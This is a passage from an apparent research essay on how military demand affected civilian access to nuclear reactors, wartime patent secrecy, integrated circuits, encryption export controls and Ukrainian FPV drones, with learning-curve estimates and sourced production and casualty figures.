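Military demand also affected which kind of reactor civilians got. Most nuclear power stations today use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away and slows the neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. These reactors need enriched uranium. Reactors that slow the neutrons with graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium, and Britain, France and Canada all began with such designs.

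Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and the Navy could get enriched uranium from the government's plants. Its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's engineers adapted a ship reactor for one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station was running less than four years after construction began, according to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* in Physics Today, and commercial firms then developed the Navy's design further. A study hosted by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, likewise describes the American commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme.

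Cowan describes this as technological lock-in, in which buyers choose a technology because earlier buyers chose it, even though another might have turned out better given the same start. An invented example shows how the learning curve could cause this. The first reactor of type A costs 100, the first of type B costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of either type by 10 per cent. Type B is therefore always cheaper when equal numbers of each have been built. If a navy builds eight of type A, the eighth costs about 73. A power company choosing between another A and the first B will then choose A, and its order makes A cheaper still. Type B would also reach 73 with its fourth reactor, but somebody would have to pay more than that for each of the first three.

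Real reactors did not follow this curve closely, because American nuclear plants became much more expensive to build from the late 1960s onwards. But uncertainty can have the same effect as cost. A power company could visit a working light-water reactor and hire people who had run one, while the advantages of a rival design might be untested.

The opposing view is that power companies had their own reasons to prefer light water. Its rivals had a fair chance. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to build their nuclear programmes around gas-cooled graphite reactors, but light water dominated the world market by the end of 1975, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Light-water reactors are smaller for the same output, and American manufacturers offered to build them at a fixed price in the 1960s. France's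 state power company expected the American design to be cheaper and pushed for it against the wishes of the country's atomic energy agency. Britain stayed with gas cooling for its next generation of reactors, and its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, supplied no electricity until 1983.

It is not clear that civilians ended up with a worse reactor, although Cowan's article reports that light water is considered inferior. The power companies' reasons for choosing light water were partly tied to the military, since their enriched uranium came from plants the United States had built for bombs. The Navy's choice probably determined which design reached the market first, and commercial calculations help explain why that design stayed in use.

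### Secrecy orders on other inventions

Nuclear research stayed secret for so long that the harm done by secrecy is difficult to measure. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied inventions in other fields that the American patent office kept secret during the war. The office could order an applicant not to disclose an invention and suspend the application, and the applicant could not appeal. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In the category that included radar, the share reached between a quarter and a third.

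The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis because they were exempt from the cancellation, so his results concern technologies such as synthetic materials and radar.

He could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. He instead used the common end date to compare patents kept secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 only for a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventions, secret patents from 1940 should do worse, relative to open patents of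 the same year, than those from 1945.

Among patents from firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such effect among the government's research contractors, who could ask for permission to share their inventions. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so the secrecy seems to have delayed further invention rather than prevented it. The citation records only begin in 1947, but Gross found a similar pattern when he followed new technical words through the titles of later patents.

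Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and this lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts reacted most. Some of them may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks they probably cut their research, because large firms reacted less even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

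To measure commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and other firms may have sold equivalent products.

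The orders did achieve their purpose, since new terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. The study is fairly good evidence that secrecy reduces civilian invention for a few years and most harms firms without a military customer.

### Why publishing the designs was not enough

Nuclear technology stayed out of private hands even though many of its secrets came out early, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The American government published a general account of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later with help from spies. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, but they could not have built it without fissile material.

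Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. A light-water reactor needs about 4 per cent and a typical bomb about 90 per cent. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight.

A gaseous diffusion plant turns the uranium into a gas and pumps it through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, so the lighter ones move slightly faster. One pass can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 4 per cent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 5.8, which takes ln 5.8 / ln 1.0043, or about 410 passes. Reaching 90 per cent takes nearly 1,700. These are theoretical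 minimums, and every pass needs pumps, cooling and electricity.

All this makes enrichment hard to do in private. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* reports that by mid-1945 power lines could deliver up to 310 megawatts to the main wartime enrichment site, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and that 200 of these went to a single plant that separated uranium with magnets. The site used about 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Using plutonium avoids enrichment but requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical works. George Orwell drew political conclusions from the cost of the bomb as early as 1945. In practice, the cost also made it possible for governments to find the plants and keep count of their output.

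This physical barrier is now lower. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs, and they fit inside an ordinary-looking factory building. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea, but not to private buyers. As enrichment became easier to hide, control came to depend more on inspections and export rules.

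Private citizens also had little reason to want a reactor. Reactors are expensive, dangerous and difficult to insure, and they produce the same electricity that people already get from the grid.

Nuclear products did spread where they were useful and safe enough. The 1946 Act gave medicine and research priority for radioactive by-products, and the first shipment from Oak Ridge went to a cancer hospital that August. Doctors now use medical isotopes in tens of millions of scans a year. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of americium, an element made in reactors. There are about 440 power reactors in some 30 countries.

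### Answers to the four questions

Military demand very probably produced nuclear power sooner than ordinary research on a peacetime budget would have. Spending the same $2.2 billion on power stations from the start might have produced it at least as soon. Shippingport opened 12 years after the first bomb, and its engineers had to solve problems that had not arisen in the wartime reactors.

Meanwhile, the American government controlled the technology, first through secrecy and ownership, and after 1954 increasingly through licences. Other governments built similar systems, and the treaty added international inspections.

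Civilians gained different kinds of access to nuclear technology at different times. Hospitals could use isotopes from 1946, and households near Pittsburgh could use nuclear electricity from 1957. American companies could own a reactor from 1954 and its fuel from 1964, but only a few manufacturers have ever been able to build a reactor. No civilian has gained control over the technology, since even the owner of a power station needs a regulator's permission for major changes.

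Control of nuclear technology stayed concentrated for several reasons, which are difficult to separate because governments restricted the same things that were physically hard to make. Between 1946 and 1954, the law was clearly the decisive barrier to private power stations. Since then, cost, scarce material and lack of demand would probably have kept reactors out of private hands even under much looser rules. For bombs, the law and the shortage of material reinforced each other. The case supports the claim that control can stay concentrated for generations, but gives much less support to the idea that military funding kept it concentrated.

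### Which parts apply to robots

Lock-in could happen again if an army ordered tens of thousands of robots with a particular joint, battery or control system. Civilian makers might then adopt that design because it was cheap and proven, even if it suited military work better than nursing. Secrecy could also do the same kind of damage it did in the 1940s. A small robotics company with one important invention and no military contract would be in the same position as the firms Gross found were most affected.

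Nuclear technology and robotics have very different physical requirements. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which only a few specialised plants can make, while robots need no comparable material. Ordinary shops already sold motors, cameras and batteries for robots before armies wanted them in large numbers, and someone can assemble a robot in a garage without a 200-megawatt power supply. Many people would also like a machine that cleans or carries things, whereas hardly anyone wanted a reactor.

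A government could still restrict robots by law, but enforcement would be harder. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and check the result against records to find out whether any is missing. That doesn't work for robot software, because someone can copy a file without removing anything. Inspectors would have to look for a part that robots need and few suppliers can make. The best candidate is probably the advanced chip, which is made in factories that cost billions of dollars.

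## Computing: chips, computers and encryption

In 1962 the American government bought every integrated circuit, or chip, that American manufacturers sold. By 1978 its share had fallen to 10 per cent, and hobbyists were buying computers to use at home. No technology better supports the claim that military demand speeds up a technology's development and civilians then take it over.

Military money explains how fast computing advanced better than it explains how civilians took it over. Civilians gained access largely because of an antitrust suit, some purchasing rules and a telephone company's licensing policy. In the 1990s they also had to fight for encryption software, which the government still classed as a munition.

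### The first computers

Gunners aim using firing tables, which list the angle needed to fire each type of shell a given distance. During the Second World War the US Army could not calculate these tables fast enough, so it paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, generally considered the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States. ENIAC needed rewiring for every new problem. Its designers then worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a successor, EDVAC, that would store its instructions in memory, as almost every computer since has done, so that a user could change them without rewiring the machine.

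Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) cites a count of at least 19 government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. The armed forces paid for most of them, usually at less than $1 million a machine. From 1949 to 1959, the federal government paid for 59 per cent of computer research at seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise credits federal funding with most early US digital computers.

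The armed forces also let the results spread. Von Neumann's report on EDVAC circulated so widely that Army lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable. In October 1945 the Army's ballistics laboratory proposed declassifying ENIAC's workings as soon as the machine ran successfully. Laboratories around the country built their own versions of a later von Neumann computer from its published plans.

Mowery thinks the armed forces did this because they expected to need a large industry and many trained people. The British and Soviet armed forces were more secretive. Britain built the Colossus electronic code-breaking machines during the war but hid their existence until the 1970s, so hardly anyone could learn from them.

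### SAGE and the people it trained

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted a network that would combine reports from many radars, track every aircraft approaching North America and direct fighters towards hostile ones. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supervised the design of this network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), and IBM supplied more than 50 large computers. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the project. During the 1950s, Air Force contracts brought in over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing.

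SAGE had limited success as a weapon. It could track bombers, but by the time the network was complete in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union also had long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop. It had more lasting value for civilians. The National Research Council credits SAGE with significantly boosting early mainframes, the large computers that businesses used. IBM also drew on the project to build a reservation system for American Airlines.

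SAGE also trained programmers. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had to write a huge amount of software when academic computer science hardly existed. It set up a division for the work, which became a separate company in 1956. Air Force pay scales limited what the company could pay, so it encouraged its programmers to move on, and many went to civilian employers. One of them said in the early 1980s that a large data-processing job of the 1970s would probably have had at least one SAGE veteran on it. Goolsbee's point about rising pay matters less here, because SAGE added to the supply of trained people.

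Small government orders could also matter. When IBM was deciding whether to fully develop the 650, which became its most successful computer of the 1950s, it forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government. Mowery reports that the expected federal sales influenced the decision. IBM eventually sold 1,800.

### Why the armed forces wanted chips

Early computers used vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and prone to burning out. In 1947 researchers at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor, a small solid device that could switch and amplify electric currents as tubes did. Bell paid for the research itself because it wanted something better than mechanical relays for its telephone exchanges.

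Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but engineers kept adding more of them, and complex equipment could fail within minutes. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a brochure from the mid-1960s, shows a twelvefold increase in active electronic components between the Second World War's B-17 bomber and the B-58 of the late 1950s.

If a machine stops when any one of its *n* parts fails, including soldered connections, and each part lasts *T* hours on average, the machine runs for about *T*/*n* hours between failures. With 10,000 parts that each last 100,000 hours, it runs for about ten hours. An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their connections into one piece of silicon, which makes *n* much smaller. In 1961 Texas Instruments built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other components. If a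 chip was as reliable as a single transistor, this computer would run about 14 times as long between failures as one built from separate components.

The Air Force claimed much of the credit for the integrated circuit, which its brochure attributes to wise policy at the Pentagon, dynamic management by the Air Force and a spirited response from industry. *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper (Slomovic 1988), gives a less flattering history, in which each service had its own plan for making electronics smaller. The Army spent $26 million on small stackable modules, the Navy deposited thin films of material on a base, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would perform a function without having separate parts.

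Two companies developed the integrated circuit outside these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in September 1958, without government funding. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, then a two-year-old company, worked out how to manufacture them in quantity.

Both companies knew what the armed forces wanted, though, and Slomovic writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind. The Air Force gave the company a $1.15 million contract once Kilby had something to show. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize. Companies would risk their own money on a device because they could be fairly sure of a customer if it worked.

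### Who paid the early prices

Most private companies did not want the first chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the chips were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. Chips were more attractive for missiles and spacecraft, because every kilogram of electronics took a great deal of fuel to lift.

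Two orders in 1962 moved chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the moon. Each computer needed about 4,000 chips, and the programme used 200,000 at $20 to $30 each. The Air Force then chose chips for the guidance system of the Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. The Computer History Museum describes Texas Instruments' work on the missile as the industry's first major programme of custom chip design. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips.

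The table shows how quickly the market changed. The sales figures and government shares come from Slomovic's paper, which takes them from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton. The average prices are also Tilton's.

| Year | Total chip sales ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
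| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

"Government" here includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military share was smaller. Some of the early figures are estimates. Another series that Mowery reproduces puts the government's share at 55 per cent in 1965, 20 per cent in 1974 and 10 per cent in 1978.

The government spent almost 30 times as much on chips in 1968 as in 1962, but its share of the market fell because civilian buying grew even faster. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates the first commercial computer with chips to 1964, from a start-up called Scientific Data Systems. IBM followed with its own in 1969. According to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), Fairchild was selling a simple chip with two logic gates for 99 cents by late 1965.

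These prices fit the learning curve well. Dividing sales by the average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output therefore rose about 3,000-fold, or between 11 and 12 doublings, while the price fell by 95 per cent, or roughly 23 per cent for each doubling. Tilton estimated that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling. The true improvement was probably greater than the fall in price, because a chip from 1968 could do more than one from 1962.

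By the same figures, American makers had sold nearly 600,000 chips by the end of 1963, while the Apollo guidance computers used only 200,000 in total. This casts doubt on NASA's claim that work on the guidance computer had consumed some 60 per cent of the world's chips by 1963, though the claim may be true of the first year.

### How the field stayed open

A government that buys an industry's entire output could easily have kept the industry to itself. Managers at Bell Labs feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, so they told the military about it only a week before the public announcement in 1948. At a private demonstration, William Shockley, one of the inventors, asked an Army official whether a rival group at Purdue University had already found the same effect and had it classified top secret. The official thought Purdue was about six months behind.

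The Army was paying for the Purdue research. Slomovic points out that Bell could keep quiet about the transistor for so long only because it had used its own money. If Purdue had invented it first, officials would have known from the start and could have classified it before anyone else heard of it. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear scientists' results no matter who paid for the research.

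Bell then taught its competitors how to make transistors. In September 1951 it held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed forces and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. In 1952 it held another on production methods for companies that had paid $25,000 for a licence. They received two thick volumes, although much of the advice concerned a type of transistor that soon became obsolete.

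AT&T had a strong reason to keep its transistor licences cheap. The Justice Department had sued it in 1949 for abusing its telephone monopoly, and high licence prices would have drawn more attention to its power. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay in telecommunications, which kept the owner of the most important semiconductor patents out of the commercial chip market. A similar decree that year made IBM license its computer patents cheaply.

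*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of the AT&T decree by matching Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and counting the later inventions that built on each group. The decree changed the terms only for Bell's patents, so if inventions based on the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth for Bell's group must be the result of the decree.

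Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 version of their study, they estimated that inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small companies. The lack of an effect in telecommunications makes sense, because Bell bought most of its telephone equipment from its own manufacturing company, so a newcomer who used the patents to build a better telephone switch had hardly anyone to sell it to. The 17 per cent is an average over all kinds of Bell patents, not just those on the transistor. Bell was already licensing the transistor before the 1956 decree, so the decree cannot be the only reason the transistor spread.

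Military purchasing rules further opened the chip industry to new companies. A missile designer who relied on one company's chip would be in trouble if that company had production problems or went bankrupt. The armed forces therefore insisted on second sourcing, which required the original maker to help another American company produce an identical part. Drawings were not enough, so companies also had to share manufacturing know-how. Slomovic notes that young companies often welcomed the rule, because large customers were more willing to design a start-up's chip into their products if an established firm could also supply it.

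The American military also bought from companies with little or no record as military suppliers, while European defence ministries mostly dealt with established ones. New firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors in 1959, but they made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. Military purchases probably did more than research contracts to bring new companies into semiconductors. Moretti and colleagues found no sign that military purchases raise private research on average, but chips in the early 1960s look like an exception.

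The Pentagon's later attempt to develop its own advanced chips was much less open. By the 1970s commercial chips were often better than those made to military specifications, so in 1980 the Pentagon started a programme for very high-speed circuits. Companies that took part faced possible classification, two sets of export rules and limits on what they could publish. The largest civilian chipmakers no longer needed the Pentagon and could refuse its terms. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gave these restrictions as a reason to stay out. The programme was supposed to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million, but it took ten years and nearly $900 million. Mowery concludes that it failed to meet its objectives, although Slomovic, writing while it was still running, thought its first phase had succeeded technically.

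### From the chip to the personal computer

In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processing circuits on one chip. The first customer was a Japanese company that wanted chips for a desk calculator, and the military had not paid for the research. In 1975 a small firm in New Mexico used a later Intel processor in the Altair, a computer that hobbyists could build from a kit for about $400. Enthusiasts formed clubs and swapped designs, and the founders of Apple showed their first computer at one of these clubs.

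The design of IBM's 1981 personal computer was easy to copy. IBM was in a hurry, so it bought most of the parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Both suppliers could also sell to other computer makers. IBM wanted a second supplier for the processor, as the Air Force would have, so Intel licensed Advanced Micro Devices to make it. Competitors soon reproduced the few parts that belonged to IBM, and within a few years IBM had lost control of the design.

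Billions of people now use computers, and anyone can still buy the parts of a desktop computer and assemble them at home, but very few companies can make the processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A new factory for such chips costs around $20 billion. Second sourcing, in which another company makes the same chip, has largely disappeared at this level because a design made for one company's factory needs a great deal of new engineering to work in another's.

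Consumer demand for computers, rather than military demand, caused this concentration. Each generation of chip factories cost more than the last, and only companies with an enormous civilian market could pay for the next one. Governments have noticed the concentration, and the American export controls on advanced chips since 2022 would be much harder to enforce if fifty companies made the chips.

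The owner of an ordinary desktop computer can replace its operating system with Linux, which is free to use and change. Owners of phones and games consoles often cannot, even though their devices contain similar chips.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century it was used mostly by governments, partly because sender and receiver had to exchange a secret key in advance. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found much the same ideas a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. As with Colossus, civilians got nothing from the British work and had to wait for someone else to repeat it.

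The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export strong encryption software. In the early 1990s the government began to approve mass-market products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The version for American customers had 128-bit keys. Breaking one of those by the same method would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

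Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already shown how hard it was to keep strong encryption inside one country. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. A three-year criminal investigation by the US Customs Service ended in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The same distinction between print and software led the State Department in 1994 to allow the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same code.

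Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is a form of speech and that requiring a licence was censorship before publication. A federal judge agreed with him in 1996, and so did two of the three judges on an appeals court panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did, so the court left no binding precedent.

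The government had tried other ways to keep its access to messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held a copy of every key, but hardly anyone bought it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. The main change came in January 2000, when the government let companies export most products with keys of any length after one technical review. People could put source code on the internet if they notified the government. Some limits remained, mainly on exports to embargoed countries and foreign governments.

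It is hard to say what finally changed the government's mind. It faced a good chance of losing in court, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and online shops needed it to protect credit card numbers. The rules did have a practical effect, even though anyone determined enough could get PGP. Millions of people outside the United States used the weak version of a browser because that was the one they could easily download. The controls worked much better on large companies, which supply most people's software, than on hobbyists.

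Civilians made a similar gain with the Global Positioning System (GPS) in the same year. The Pentagon had built the satellites for military use and deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. Some users got around this with ground stations that measured the error and broadcast a correction. The military had also developed ways to deny the signal in one region instead of degrading it everywhere. Clinton had the added errors switched off at the start of May 2000. Existing civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate, but the American government still owns and runs the satellites.

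### Would computing have developed as quickly without the military?

There is a good case that the computing industry would have developed without military support. Private companies paid for the invention of the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor, and Bell needed better switches with or without the Cold War. Slomovic reports the view that government involvement brought the industry forward by "a few years" at best. J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, built a computer in 1951 to manage its bakeries. Japanese chipmakers had very few military customers and grew by selling to makers of radios and calculators. By the 1980s, their American competitors were asking the US government for protection.

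Both examples depended on earlier American work. Lyons based its computer on one at Cambridge University, whose designer had attended lectures by the ENIAC team. The Japanese companies started with American licences. The two examples show that civilian demand could sustain the technology once it existed, which is easier than paying for the first expensive versions.

Tilton's figures allow a rough estimate of how much later chips would have developed without government orders. By the end of 1965 makers had sold about 12 million chips, about 3 million of them to civilians. Total sales had reached 3 million early that year, so if makers learn only by producing more, losing the government's orders would have set them back by about a year. But civilians bought most of their 3 million after government orders had helped to bring the price down. In 1963, when a chip cost over $30 on average, civilians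 spent only about $1 million on them. The delay would therefore have been longer than a year, and Slomovic's estimate of a few years seems about right.

The average price of a chip fell by about 40 per cent a year between 1962 and 1968, so a three-year delay would have left civilian buyers paying more than four times as much at any given date. The first computers might have been delayed longer, because federal money paid for so much of the early research and business demand was small until the 1950s.

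This money could also have come from civilian sources. Apollo was a civilian programme, although the government would hardly have funded it so generously without the Cold War. If a civilian agency had bought the same chips for weather satellites, the makers would have learned just as much. Without SAGE, the thousands of engineers who worked on it would presumably have built something else.

### Answers to the four questions

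Military demand brought computing forward, probably by a few years for chips and perhaps by more for computers, assuming nobody else would have placed the orders. If a civilian agency had spent the same money, computing might have advanced about as quickly.

Nobody had complete control in the meantime. AT&T held the main semiconductor patents until 1956, and the government could have classified far more than it did. The government used its power as the main customer to make companies share their designs. For encryption, it relied on export licences, which kept strong products from many foreign users for about a decade.

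Businesses could buy computers from the early 1950s, and individuals from the mid-1970s. Dozens of companies made chips within a few years of Kilby's demonstration, but only a few can make the most advanced ones today. Civilians have gained the most control over software on ordinary desktop computers.

The outcome depended on a useful product, a price that kept falling and several decisions by the American government. Because the government broke up patent control and required second sources, the history of chips is only weak evidence that capability spreads regardless of what governments want. Encryption is better evidence, since the government tried for years to stop it from spreading. It failed to keep encryption from the people who wanted it most, though it had more success with everyone else.

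## Small drones in Ukraine

As with encryption, civilians had small drones before a state tried to limit who could use them. By 2022 photographers were flying camera quadcopters bought in shops, and hobbyists were racing smaller ones built from parts sold online. Ukraine's armed forces then wanted both kinds in very large numbers. More than 160 companies now build first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine, and volunteers assemble them at home. But nearly all of these drones go to the armed forces, and a civilian who builds one can't freely fly it outdoors.

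### A racing drone as a weapon

A quadcopter has four propellers, each with its own electric motor. A small computer reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the aircraft steady. A shop-bought camera drone does much of the flying itself and can hover over one spot, which makes it good for watching the enemy. An FPV drone is faster and harder to fly, and its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera.

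Drones built for racing were also suited to attack. They are powerful for their weight, so they can carry a small explosive. Because they crash often in races, hobby suppliers already sold cheap parts that were easy to swap. The software was also free, and Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian makers widely use Betaflight, a published flight-control program.

Soldiers in Ukraine began using drones to find targets in 2014 and to drop explosives in 2015, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. First-person-view (FPV) drones followed in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells. An FPV drone flies into its target and explodes, so it can be used only once. These drones gave small units their own precise weapon. The head of a Ukrainian arms makers' association, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль*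 (2026), says that artillery could take from 20 minutes to several hours to strike a target after it was spotted, and that drones cut this to a few minutes. He describes the result as a civilian technology turned into a mass guided weapon, which is a clear case of spin-on.

### Output and price

The totals for all types of drone below come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The FPV figures come from the defence minister, as reported in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). The 2024 FPV figure is an estimate based on the minister's statement that the 2025 figure was almost two and a half times that of 2024.

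| Year | Drones of all types produced | FPV drones supplied to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | see below |

The plan for 2026 may already be out of date. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), a former member of parliament now serving in the army says Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million FPVs alone. One soldier's figure is weak evidence by itself, but it fits two others. In January, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. The arms makers' association says that by April the armed forces had received over 92 per cent of the previous year's volume. If that refers to FPVs, they received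 nearly 2.8 million in three or four months, a rate of at least 8 million a year.

Some of the growth figures in the press are wrong. In October the defence ministry announced that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026) reported this as a 370 per cent rise in production, but the ministry was counting deliveries, which had risen by almost 270 per cent.

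An FPV drone typically costs a few hundred dollars. Scripps News gives a price of $300. Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны* reports that the ministry set aside over 110 billion hryvnias for a planned purchase of 4.5 million FPVs, or about $580 each. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy the target. At $500 a drone, each destroyed target would take $1,250 to $2,500 worth of drones, which is very little compared with the price of a tank.

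### The share of casualties

Ukrainian official figures attribute about 70 per cent of recent Russian casualties to drones. For September 2026, the General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or put out of action for good, 32,739 of them by drones, as Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports. Other estimates are similar but measure different things:

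- OSW gives 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, citing a New York Times report of March 2025.
- The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone.
- A mid-2026 article in the Kyiv Independent gives around 80 per cent of all casualties on the battlefield, so it includes Ukrainians.
- Ukraine's commander-in-chief has said up to 70 per cent, but the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* makes clear that he meant weapons and equipment, not people.

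Most of these figures come from one side in the war, and the method probably favours drones because they film their own attacks, while often nobody films the effects of shells and mines. Ukrainian units also receive rewards for hits they can prove on video.

Ukraine claims that drones alone killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russians between January and late October 2026, or about 30,000 a month. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), an outside estimate, puts Russian casualties of all kinds at about 1.4 million by mid-2026, or about 27,000 a month since the invasion. Both figures can be true only if Russian losses have risen well above their earlier average, which Ukraine says has happened. It seems fairly safe to say that drones cause most of the casualties, but their exact share is uncertain.

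### Who builds them

OSW counted 41 new companies in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Almost all the industry's recent growth has come from drones. The drone companies lost money in the first year of the full-scale war, but by 2024 they had revenues of up to 100 billion hryvnias (about $2.4 billion) and profits of nearly 14 billion hryvnias.

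The home workshops began because the state gave drone units far too little money early in the war. Volunteers raised funds from the public, and many began assembling drones themselves. Russia can't easily bomb production that takes place in thousands of flats, and a volunteer can build exactly what one unit asks for. But the drones varied widely in quality and in how they worked. OSW found that Ukraine's separate drone branch was operating more than 250 models.

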